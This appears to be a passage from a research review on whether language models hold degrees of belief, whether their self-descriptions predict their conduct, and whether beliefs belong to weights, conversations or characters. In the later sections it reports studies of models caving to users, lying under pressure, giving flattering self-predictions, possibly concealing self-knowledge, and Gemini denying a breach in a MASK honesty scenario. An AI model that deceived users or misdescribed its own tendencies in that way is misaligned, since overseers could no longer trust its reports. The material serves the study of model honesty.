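The preferences may depend only on the action and the outcome, not on other details of the case. Otherwise one could explain anything a model does by saying that it prefers that action for that particular patient. The drawback is that if older patients are in fact more often ill, a model that tests them only because its developers told it to would seem to have an unreported belief about their health.

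Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on cases involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. For each topic, they took 200 cases, asked the models for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, and repeated this five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

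In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information about the outcome that the stated probability lacked. Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each patient's condition from the stated probability. Adding the model's decision reduced the program's squared error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and about 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Some individual reductions were much larger, such as 22 per cent for DeepSeek on heart disease. The models did better on the second condition. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations, the results were compatible with a weaker version of the condition in six, and only Llama on fever violated it.

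Failing the first condition doesn't show that a model has no degree of belief, because the report may be a noisy measure of it. If a model's degrees of belief that two patients are ill are 0.25 and 0.35, it might still say "30 per cent" for both. It will more often diagnose the second patient, who is also more likely to be ill if the model is any good. Over many such patients, the decisions will give information about who is ill that the reports don't, even though both come from the same degree of belief. Rounding would have the same effect. To avoid this problem, a researcher has to infer the degree of belief from more than one answer.

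### One number behind sixteen answers

That is what Smolin and Wilder do when they infer a latent belief. For each case, they ask a model 16 questions that all depend on the same unknown. Three ask how likely it is: one for a number, one for a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a range of percentages. The other 13 ask for decisions. One is an open decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. The rest come in three framings:

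- screen if the probability of disease is at least τ;
- screen, given that missing a case costs r times as much as screening a healthy patient;
- accept or decline a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise.

Each framing appears with r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, or the equivalent thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. An agent who only wants the best average result should treat the three framings alike.

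Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. The kidney cases came from an American health survey and the Werewolf cases from games between AI models. In the third domain, a model read the materials of a social-science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average response. The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

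The analysis assumes that a model's 16 answers about a case are related only through one latent belief, z. As z rises, so do the probabilities that the model states and the chance that it will screen the patient, vote against the player or take the bet. Smolin and Wilder estimated the strength of these relationships from some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three stated probabilities and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the stated probabilities.

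For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Giving each model two latent numbers instead of one, or allowing more complicated relationships between z and the answers, made almost no difference.

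In this analysis, every decision question has its own settings, so a model could be predictable even if it paid no attention to the payoffs. A second version is stricter. It uses the same two settings, α and β, for all the thresholds, costs and bets:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ].

Here logit x is the logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. If α is 0, the model is as likely to act as not when z equals τ, and β determines how sharply its probability of acting changes as z moves away from τ.

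In the bet on Jamie, z is 0.6 and τ is 1/3. The corresponding odds are 1.5 and 0.5, so the logits differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. With α = 0 and β = 1, the odds of accepting are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. With β = 2 they are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. A model with a latent belief of 0.6 would thus refuse the bet a quarter of the time with β = 1, or a tenth of the time with β = 2, just because its choices are noisy. One refusal is therefore weak evidence against attributing that belief to the model. Five refusals in five separate conversations would be much stronger evidence, because with β = 1 they would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times.

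A general reluctance to act would make α negative. At α = −1.5 and β = 1, a model with z = 0.6 would accept only 40 per cent of the time, and it would need a latent belief of about 0.69 to be as likely to accept as to refuse. An observer who knew of this reluctance could still attribute the 60 per cent belief to the model while expecting it to refuse.

The stricter version allowed Smolin and Wilder to run a harder test. They fitted α and β to two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with the three domains, or did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For example, values fitted to kidney screening thresholds and Werewolf votes helped to predict bets on experiments. The predictions were considerably less accurate for weaker models.

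Smolin and Wilder also tested how well one stated probability alone could predict a model's decisions. They scored predictions by how far they exceeded chance, which is 50 per cent for ranking pairs. If all the other answers ranked 90 per cent of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranked 87 per cent correctly, the stated probability would recover 37/40, or about 92 per cent, of the predictive performance. The actual figure was over 90 per cent for the best models, but the stated probability was much less predictive for weak models. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about stated probabilities, because strong models' reports evidently reflect the quantity that guides their decisions in these tasks, though we may not know why.

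Framing mattered less for stronger models. Smolin and Wilder estimated the latent belief at which each model switched from not acting to acting, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the instructions in all three framings. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models often needed a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, which is the pattern in the case of Jamie. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have a degree of belief, since in every framing it becomes more likely to act as the same latent number rises. They also suggest that it may not hold this belief as a probability that it looks up and compares with a threshold.

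These results look much better than those of Pal and colleagues, probably partly because the models are stronger. But the tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder offered fixed payoffs rather than market prices, which might change a model's estimate, and they allowed their main analysis to vary by question. Running the newer models on the Metaculus bets would help show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

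### A belief or a shared cue?

The 16 answers about a patient might agree because they all depend on the same feature of the text. Suppose a model has learned to give high numbers, recommend tests and accept bets whenever a patient is over 65. Its answers would be strongly correlated across patients, and a single latent number would predict them well, but that number would only reflect whether the patient is over 65.

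Smolin and Wilder's supplement doesn't compare their predictions with those of a program given only the case, or test whether one model's answers can be predicted from another's. Its measure of explained variation compares the predictions with always guessing the average answer to a question, which is a much weaker baseline.

The two missing comparisons would test different things. If a program could predict a model's decisions from age and blood pressure as well as from its stated probabilities, an observer wouldn't need the latent belief to predict them, though beliefs about patients ought to depend on such facts. If GLM-5's answers predicted Terra's decisions as well as Terra's own answers did, the latent belief would reflect what any competent reader would think and would tell us little about Terra in particular. Two doctors who agree about a patient both have beliefs, but to test whether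 one doctor's choices follow her own beliefs, we have to look at patients on whom they differ. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment comes closer to such a test because it samples several lines of reasoning about one case while holding the text of the case fixed.

The effect of the thresholds is harder to explain by a shared cue. A model that tests everyone over 65 would make the same decisions whether the threshold was 5 or 33 per cent. To follow the instructions as closely as Terra does, a model needs a graded quantity that it can compare with a percentage. It could build this from many cues, but a quantity that combines the evidence, appears in reports and determines decisions by comparison with a threshold already does most of what a degree of belief should do.

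A tester could go further by changing what the cue means. She could tell the model that every patient comes from a clinic that admits older people only after a test has shown that their kidneys are healthy. If the model has a belief about the disease, it should now give older patients lower probabilities, and also stop recommending tests for them and decline the bets. If it only has separate habits tied to age, it might correct its stated probability but keep recommending the tests.

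### Beyond single decisions

Every decision in Smolin and Wilder's experiments is a single choice about one unknown with two possible answers. But someone who believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda also relies on that belief in directions, explanations and plans, which don't come with a threshold. Even the Werewolf task asks about only one player at one point in a game, so the model never faces the consequences of its vote. Smolin and Wilder call moving beyond such decisions an important topic for future work.

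There is some evidence that longer tasks are harder. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines how models revise their beliefs in games that last several rounds, and compares each revision with the one that follows from probability theory. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs matched the correct revisions substantially better than their stated beliefs did, but both got worse as play went on. A latent belief inferred from stated probabilities at the start of such a game might therefore be a poor guide to the model's later moves.

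Models also judge their own chances when they decide whether to take on a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model it tested was overconfident about succeeding, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at telling success from failure, apart from a trend among the Claude models. So the improvement Smolin and Wilder found in more capable models may not extend to every kind of judgement.

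Results about particular models also become outdated quickly. The strongest models Pal and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5, and Smolin and Wilder tested models up to GPT-5.6 Terra. Developers have released stronger models since. The trend across the nine models gives some reason to expect them to do at least as well on Smolin and Wilder's tasks, but someone would have to test them to confirm it.

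### Is the attribution literally true?

Keeling and Street argue against two non-literal readings of researchers' statements that a model is "75 per cent confident". The first is that the phrase is shorthand for the probability of the next token. They reject this because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and physics, not just in claims about which word comes next. The second is that researchers mean only that they can get a useful number out of the model, whatever it reflects. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and warn that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if a model's confidence is distinct from the number it gives.

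In 2024, Keeling and Street thought it plausible that language models have degrees of belief but found the evidence inconclusive. They distinguish two views of what a degree of belief is. *Behaviourists*, in the sense common in economics, treat it as a number that can be derived from an agent's choices, if those choices are consistent enough. *Mentalists* treat it as a real state of mind that helps cause the choices. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute degrees of belief to models must have the mentalist view in mind, partly because these researchers cite reports and answer frequencies rather than consistent choices. This argument concerns only what the researchers mean, and they could still be wrong that models have such states.

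The two papers from 2026 report choices made by models. These choices give a behaviourist fairly good grounds for saying that GPT-5.6 Terra has degrees of belief about kidney patients and werewolves, but poor grounds for saying the same of Gemma 3 4B. Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs to models is useful for prediction. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

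A mentalist would want to know what produces both the report and the choice. Part of the answer may be the models' written reasoning, because Smolin and Wilder's prompts told them to reason before answering. If a model writes that Jamie is about 60 per cent likely to be a werewolf and that this is above one-third, then accepts the bet, the written estimate has helped to cause the choice. It is harder to explain why the model arrives at a similar estimate in a new conversation, where it can't see what it wrote before. The two conversations share only the transcript and the weights, so either the model works out the estimate afresh each time from the same evidence, or the transcript reliably produces some state that is already there before the model starts to write.

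## Do a model's statements about itself predict its conduct?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how often it would give up a correct answer because someone disagreed with it, and it replies, "Almost never." It may have some information about its own tendencies, or it may just be repeating what its training text says about AI assistants. Similarly, a new nurse might say she would stay calm in an emergency because nurses are supposed to, and she could turn out to be right even though she wasn't drawing on any knowledge of herself.

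A model's self-description is accurate if it matches what the model does. The model believes the description if it also guides the model's behavior in other tasks, for example if a model that says it gives in easily asks for a second opinion before changing an answer. The description rests on self-access if it depends on the model's own tendencies, and not just on what anyone could say about assistants. The nurse's statement is accurate and she believes it, but it doesn't rest on self-access. A model that could tell it gave in easily, but denied it, would have self-access and make a false statement that it didn't believe.

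### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested accuracy and self-access together. They compared nine models' predictions about themselves with the models' behaviour in nine evaluations. The models came from six companies, and they ran the three strongest (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with and without a reasoning step.

One evaluation measures how often a model gives in to a user. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 exam subjects. Whenever it is right, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers record how often the model switches. Separately, they describe this situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. Other evaluations measure accuracy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. In one, the model works as an airline's agent while a customer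 keeps demanding something that company policy forbids.

Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across situations, such as exam subjects. A perfect predictor would score close to 1, and a model that gave the same number for every situation would score 0. The models averaged 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted for every subject that it would give in 0 per cent of the time. The average rose to 0.19 when the models were given their measured rates in other situations, and to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions.

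To find out whether these predictions contained anything specific to the model making them, Blandfort and Pawar used three controls. One was a baseline from observed behaviour: they predicted each model's rates by averaging those of the other models, without asking the model anything. This scored 0.53. The comparison is a little unfair to the self-descriptions, because the baseline uses measurements that the models never saw. But it helps to show how much of a behaviour is peculiar to one model. If r is the baseline's correlation with a model's rates, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows, the peculiar share is roughly

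1 − (r/c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, it would be 0.56. Blandfort and Pawar's estimates range from about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models tend to find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy. A model could therefore know itself perfectly and hardly beat the baseline on exams. It had much more to know about itself in the airline task, but self-descriptions scored only 0.01 there. (That figure is imprecise, because it rests on seven situations per model.)

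As another control, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also compared each model's predictions about itself with every other model's behaviour, to test whether the predictions transferred. When the models had seen the exact questions, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the predictions had drawn on self-access, they should have fitted the model's own behaviour clearly better than that of other models.

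| What the question contained | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The last column has an advantage because averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors. The general question's lead in the first row also depends on wording. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, that lead disappeared when the researchers removed the word "you" from the whole description. But asking a model about itself did no better in any version than asking about AI agents in general.

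Asking models about themselves did make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results. They also noticed that models often answered "would you" with a statement of policy ("I would not"), but answered the general question with an estimate of frequency. Someone who says she would never betray a friend may likewise be making a commitment rather than a forecast. A model's false "0 per cent" is therefore weak evidence that it has a false belief about itself.

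The models might also have had accurate beliefs and hidden them. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique that asks only how many of the behaviours on a list someone would engage in, so that no one has to admit to a particular one. The six smaller models' answers still didn't predict their behaviour, but the researchers accept that they can't fully separate concealment from ignorance.

More capable models weren't detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, the strongest models' correlations were 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Across all twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting, accuracy on exam questions had a correlation of 0.48 with the quality of self-descriptions. This could reflect a real trend, but a correlation that large could easily arise by chance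 with only twelve combinations.

An exploratory test found something closer to self-access. When models saw exam questions and predicted how well another named model would do on them, their predictions fitted their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). They had probably tried to answer the questions themselves first. Doing so gives a model some information about itself, but doesn't require any belief about which tendencies are its own.

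### Judging one's own sentences

Grammar offers a more direct test of self-access, because a model's weights determine how probable it finds any sentence. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of nearly identical sentences, S₁ and S₂, only one of which was grammatical. They calculated each model's preference from the probabilities,

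log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

and compared it with the model's answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of a very similar model. Some of the models were ideal for this comparison because they differed only in the random numbers that their training started from.

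The models did well on grammar whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities, but the two measures agreed only weakly, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25 even within one model. After Song and colleagues controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. They found the same when they asked the models which word best continued a text, even with nonsense texts that had no right answer.

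So a model can judge sentences accurately without privileged access to its own probabilities. But the questions were about English, and a model could answer them from what it had learned about grammar, without trying to describe itself. The most similar pairs of models also left little room for a model's answers to fit its own probabilities better than the other model's, because the two models' probabilities were so alike. The less similar pairs left more room for such an advantage, but none appeared.

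### Reporting what training has taught

Results are more positive for fine-tuned models. Song and colleagues describe two such experiments. In one, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then say, "The code I write is insecure." In the other, by Binder and colleagues, models learned to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, and predicted them better than other models trained on the same facts did.

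Song and colleagues suggest that Betley's models might have learned from earlier training text that people who write insecure code describe it that way. They also note that Binder's comparison didn't control for how similar the models were. Neither objection makes the self-descriptions inaccurate. A model's warning that its code is insecure is useful to users even if the model learned to give it by association.

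Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ruled out that kind of association by teaching models preferences that nobody could guess. They trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as which hotel Prometheus would prefer. Each character had a random weight pᵢ between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as price or noise, and preferred the option with the higher score,

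U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ).

The models saw only the choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked them how heavily they had weighted each attribute.

After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's choices fitted the intended weights well (correlation 0.82), but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, though the model had never been trained to report its weights. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report their weights in the same way, and two of them tended to report the reverse of what their choices implied.

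Atkinson and colleagues then looked for evidence that the same stored preferences produced both the choices and the reports. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately. The parts of the added weights that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting in the accurate models, where the average similarity was 0.34, than in the inaccurate ones, where it was 0.08. This is good evidence of self-access, meaning that a report has the same cause as the behaviour it describes. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model lacks self-access. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences correctly through a separate mechanism.

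They didn't test whether the models believed their reports. A tester could do so by asking a model to brief a travel agent on Prometheus's behalf and checking whether the brief followed the weights the model had reported.

These results are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar because the tasks differ so much. Prometheus's taste in hotels is a fixed set of five numbers that the model uses whenever it chooses for him. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's tendency to give in to users exists only as a pattern across many separate computations, so any one of them may contain nothing for a report to draw on.

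Blandfort and Pawar taught four models to predict how their tendency to say "yes" varied with the kind of question, but the training also changed that tendency. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly reflected how it had behaved before training. The improvement in prediction didn't transfer broadly to other evaluations.

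### Stated principles and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote 23 general questions about principles, each with ten paraphrases, and several concrete scenarios to go with each question. They measured the gap as

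D = |Pr(principle in the scenarios) − Pr(principle when asked)|.

A model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but followed it in half the scenarios would have a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. Gu, Wang and Han left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of this comparison because it usually declined to take a side on the general questions, though it chose one in concrete scenarios.

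Some of these gaps aren't inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five but wouldn't have a car swerve into two people to save five, and someone can hold both views. Other questions weren't about the model. One asked whether *people* put looks before money when they choose a partner, and the scenario then told the model to choose as Peter or as Kate. It chose the better-looking partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender, although only the genders had changed. The explanation apparently left out what had made the difference, which counts against self-access in that case.

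Gu and colleagues mainly test whether a model's general statement guides its particular choices, which bears on whether the model believes the statement. They don't test self-access, since they never compare a model's statements with another model's choices.

### Acting on beliefs in a role

In the trust game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The other player gets three times that amount and decides how much to return. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, had three models play the first player as 50 characters. They also asked each model how attributes such as age or openness affect trust. They then compared its ranking of age groups, for example, with the average amount its characters in each group sent. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

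When the models ranked groups by general trust, without hearing about the game, the median correlation was 0.80 for Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B and 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B. Explaining the game first lowered it to 0.40 for Gemma and the smaller Llama and left it at about 0.50 for the larger Llama. Asking for the number of dollars gave 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and zero for the smaller one, and the models exaggerated how much the attributes would matter. All these figures are rough because the correlation for a yes-or-no attribute, such as US citizenship, can only be 1 or −1, so guessing would produce a perfect match half the time.

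Mannekote and colleagues also put a model's own stated beliefs in the prompt before it played. The match between beliefs and choices rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When the researchers supplied slightly altered rankings instead, the Llama models' choices matched those much less well, at 0.30 and −0.14. This is some evidence that the Llama models' own statements were connected to how they played, and that the models weren't simply following whatever the prompt contained, though with so few attributes it could also be noise.

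In games of up to six rounds, the models also predicted how much a character would send to a partner who always tried to return the same amount. The models mostly made larger errors when predicting further ahead. These predictions test only whether a model can foresee its own play in a role. A model that wrongly predicts what a cautious pensioner will send may have misjudged the pensioner, so the error is weak evidence of whether it could predict its own choices without a role.

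## Does the belief belong to the model, the conversation or the character?

If Alice says that Burundi is south of Rwanda and Bob says that it is north, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. Inconsistency requires one believer to hold both beliefs, so before calling a language model inconsistent, an observer has to show that the conflicting answers belong to the same believer.

Suppose one user tells a model to answer as a flat-earther, and another user tells the same model to answer as an astronomer. In the first conversation, the model says that the Earth is flat and that ships sailing south eventually meet a wall of ice. In the second, it says that the Earth is round and that ships can sail around Antarctica. The same weights produced both sets of answers. A tester who pooled the answers would find one believer with contradictory beliefs, while a tester who kept the conversations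 separate would find two consistent believers. Or there may be a single believer that thinks the Earth is round and plays the flat-earther because the user asked it to.

### The weights or the conversation?

The belief might belong to the weights, since they store most of what a model has learned in training. The flat-earther and the astronomer would then be one believer, which contradicts itself unless it is pretending in one of the conversations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers rejects this view because a model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too wildly between contexts to fit any one character. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) that attributing beliefs and desires to the model as a whole doesn't predict its behaviour well enough.

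For some beliefs, ruling out the weights as the holder seems too strict. If a model places Burundi south of Rwanda in 990 out of 1,000 new conversations, an observer can predict its answer in the next one without knowing anything about that conversation. The weights are a poor candidate for the holder of a belief mainly when the belief depends on what the user has said.

The computer that runs the model is no better a candidate for holding the belief, because a service may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

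Chalmers concludes that we talk to virtual entities he calls threads, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation. On this view, the flat-earther and the astronomer are different believers, so they don't contradict each other. A thread continues even if the service switches to another model halfway through the conversation. If the assistant places Burundi south of Rwanda before the switch and north of it afterwards, the same believer has given both answers.

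Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models partway through a conversation creates a new believer. Their reason is that a model stores intermediate results as it processes each token and can use them to compute later ones. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the new line, and the line ended with that word. If another model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the stored plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. So Beckmann and Butlin would rather attribute beliefs to the instance, one model in one conversation, than to the thread.

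This also answers the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, Llama 3 70B can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 stored connections when it processes the 101st token. That count doesn't show that any of them carries a belief. The rabbit example is better evidence, though it concerns a plan rather than a belief.

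Goldstein and Lederman start from interpretationism. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they look for entities whose behaviour one can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They conclude that these entities are instances, which they expect to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals the prompt sets. On this description, an instance can play a flat-earther because the prompt asks it to, without believing that the Earth is flat.

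### The character

A model can also change character within a single conversation. Chalmers often hears from people who believe that their long conversations with a chatbot have brought out a conscious being, which he calls Aura. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues that reproduced something similar. Lu and colleagues first had three open models play 275 roles and compared the models' activations. In Gemma 2 27B, only four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. In all three models, the main direction separated roles like teacher and librarian from roles like ghost and demon.

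Lu and colleagues then had a long conversation with Qwen 3 32B about its own experience. The model's activations drifted steadily away from the assistant end of this direction, and it began to say that it was conscious. When they held its activations near the assistant end, it stopped behaving like Aura.

Beckmann and Butlin edited the internal states a model had stored during its earlier replies, while leaving the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, and the edited model called itself a "language model" in all ten. This preliminary result comes from one model, but it suggests that a character persists partly through stored internal states as well as through the text.

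They suggest two ways in which a character could be a believer. It might exist only within one conversation, so that a new believer appears each time the assistant takes on the character of Aura. Or it might be the same believer in every conversation where the model adopts that character. In that case, a user who lost her account and got the same model to become Aura again would be talking to the Aura she knew.

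| The believer | What counts as one believer | Contradictions this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything one model produces | Only those between different models |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the model changes | Those between conversations |
| Instance | One model in one conversation | Those between conversations, and across a change of model |
| Character in one conversation | The part of an instance with one character | Those the instance removes, and across a change of character |
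| Character across conversations | Every appearance of a character in one model | Those between different characters or models |

Each view has a drawback. If a change of character creates a new believer, that believer immediately has access to everything the old one had stored. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. He kept his memories, and people generally regard him as the same person before and after the accident.

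If a character is one believer across conversations, it can believe both p and not-p. For example, two users might each give Aura credible but incompatible news about an event after its training ended. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person's beliefs changing over time with her experiences. But a person can remember and correct her earlier beliefs, whereas what is said in one conversation isn't available in the other. For beliefs about the news, at least, it seems better to attribute the belief to the conversation than to the character.

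Beckmann and Butlin count a part that a model plays as a character in this sense only if it has a stable profile that someone can recognise again, and they think that a model playing Charles Darwin usually lacks one. The flat-earther is probably also just a role, so even on their views both conversations may belong to the ordinary assistant.

### Five lines of reasoning about one case

Even two conversations that begin with the same text can diverge, for example when a model that reasons before answering notices a different clue in each. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases in each of three domains. Each model wrote five separate passages of reasoning per case, for example about how likely Jamie is to be a werewolf. Smolin and Wilder then asked for a probability five times after each passage, in separate continuations, which gave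 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 reports per model in each domain.

If the passage made no difference, reports that followed the same one would be no more alike than reports that followed different ones. The intraclass correlation measures how far this is from being true:

ICC = variance between passages / (variance between passages + variance within passages).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 if the passage makes no difference to the report and 1 if it completely determines the report. Suppose the average report varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the reports after any one passage vary around their average by the same amount. The ICC is then 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. Two reports would typically differ by about 14 points if they followed the same passage and by 20 if they followed different ones.

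Smolin and Wilder typically found ICCs of around 0.5, so the passage accounted for about half the variation in a model's reports on a given case. The reports may still have varied little, since a model whose reports all fell between 59 and 61 per cent could have the same ICC.

They also tested whether the passage affected decisions. They sampled 20 passages per case, asked all 16 of their questions after each, and then used the stated probabilities to predict the decisions and vice versa. The predictions were usually better, sometimes substantially, when the evidence and the predicted answers followed the same passage, but evidence from a different passage on the same case still helped. An observer can therefore use a model's answers in earlier conversations to predict what it will do in a new one, but once the new conversation is under way, what the model has already written there is usually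 better evidence of its next decision.

This is a reason to attribute some beliefs to instances, but it doesn't show that every line of reasoning has its own believer. A detective who reviewed the same evidence on five mornings might reach five slightly different conclusions, and we would say that she kept changing her mind. The passage might also sway any reader. A tester could give Gemma's reasoning to DeepSeek and ask for a probability. If DeepSeek's reports followed the passage just as closely, the effect would depend little on who wrote the reasoning.

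### Believing or playing a part

The flat-earther might not believe what it says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is hard to determine. An agent's actions depend on its beliefs and desires, and an observer who knows any two of these three can often work out the third. With animals, one can usually guess the desires, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. The flat-earther's answers fit a model that believes the Earth is flat and wants to inform the user as well as they fit one that believes the Earth is round and wants to play along.

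Smith and colleagues found examples that seem to fall on each side. In a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the prompt described Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asked it about a security breach. Gemini denied the breach, but wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers followed MASK scenarios with "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini.

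They got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim, although convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Smith and colleagues think the prompt really changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a tester who compared it with what Gemini says in other conversations would be wrong to call it a lie.

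Gemini might instead have been obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, and neither did telling Gemini that it was a fictional or much less plausible character. But "pretend" implies that the model is really something else and can stop pretending, so an obedient model might drop the pretence more readily than an identity it was simply told it had. Evidence could change Gemini's answer, which is a better sign of belief.

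A tester could also ask the model whether its situation seems realistic. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see particular prompts in real use. The larger, newer models generally found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. But the question itself may make a model notice that a scene is artificial, and the model could have taken the President at face value until then.

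Another approach is to challenge the claim and see whether the model relies on it elsewhere. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did both with models playing 15 historical figures and types. They wrote a false belief from the character's era into the model's side of the conversation, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible aether. They then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

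After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B defended the era's false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 35 per cent of the time. The rate of defence was 65 per cent for true claims that the character would also have accepted, so the model gave up the false beliefs much more readily than the true ones. A more thorough method trained the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on its own reflections in that role. The model then defended the false beliefs 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time. Probes also showed a larger internal shift after this training than after the simpler kind.

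These results suggest that ordinary role-play is often shallow, but that training can gradually turn a role into something more like belief. However, a good actor playing a stubborn man will also defend the character's opinions, so a high score may reflect commitment to the role. A low score is also ambiguous, because the models often retracted a claim while staying in character. The real Darwin, for example, might have hesitated on hearing that many experts disagreed.

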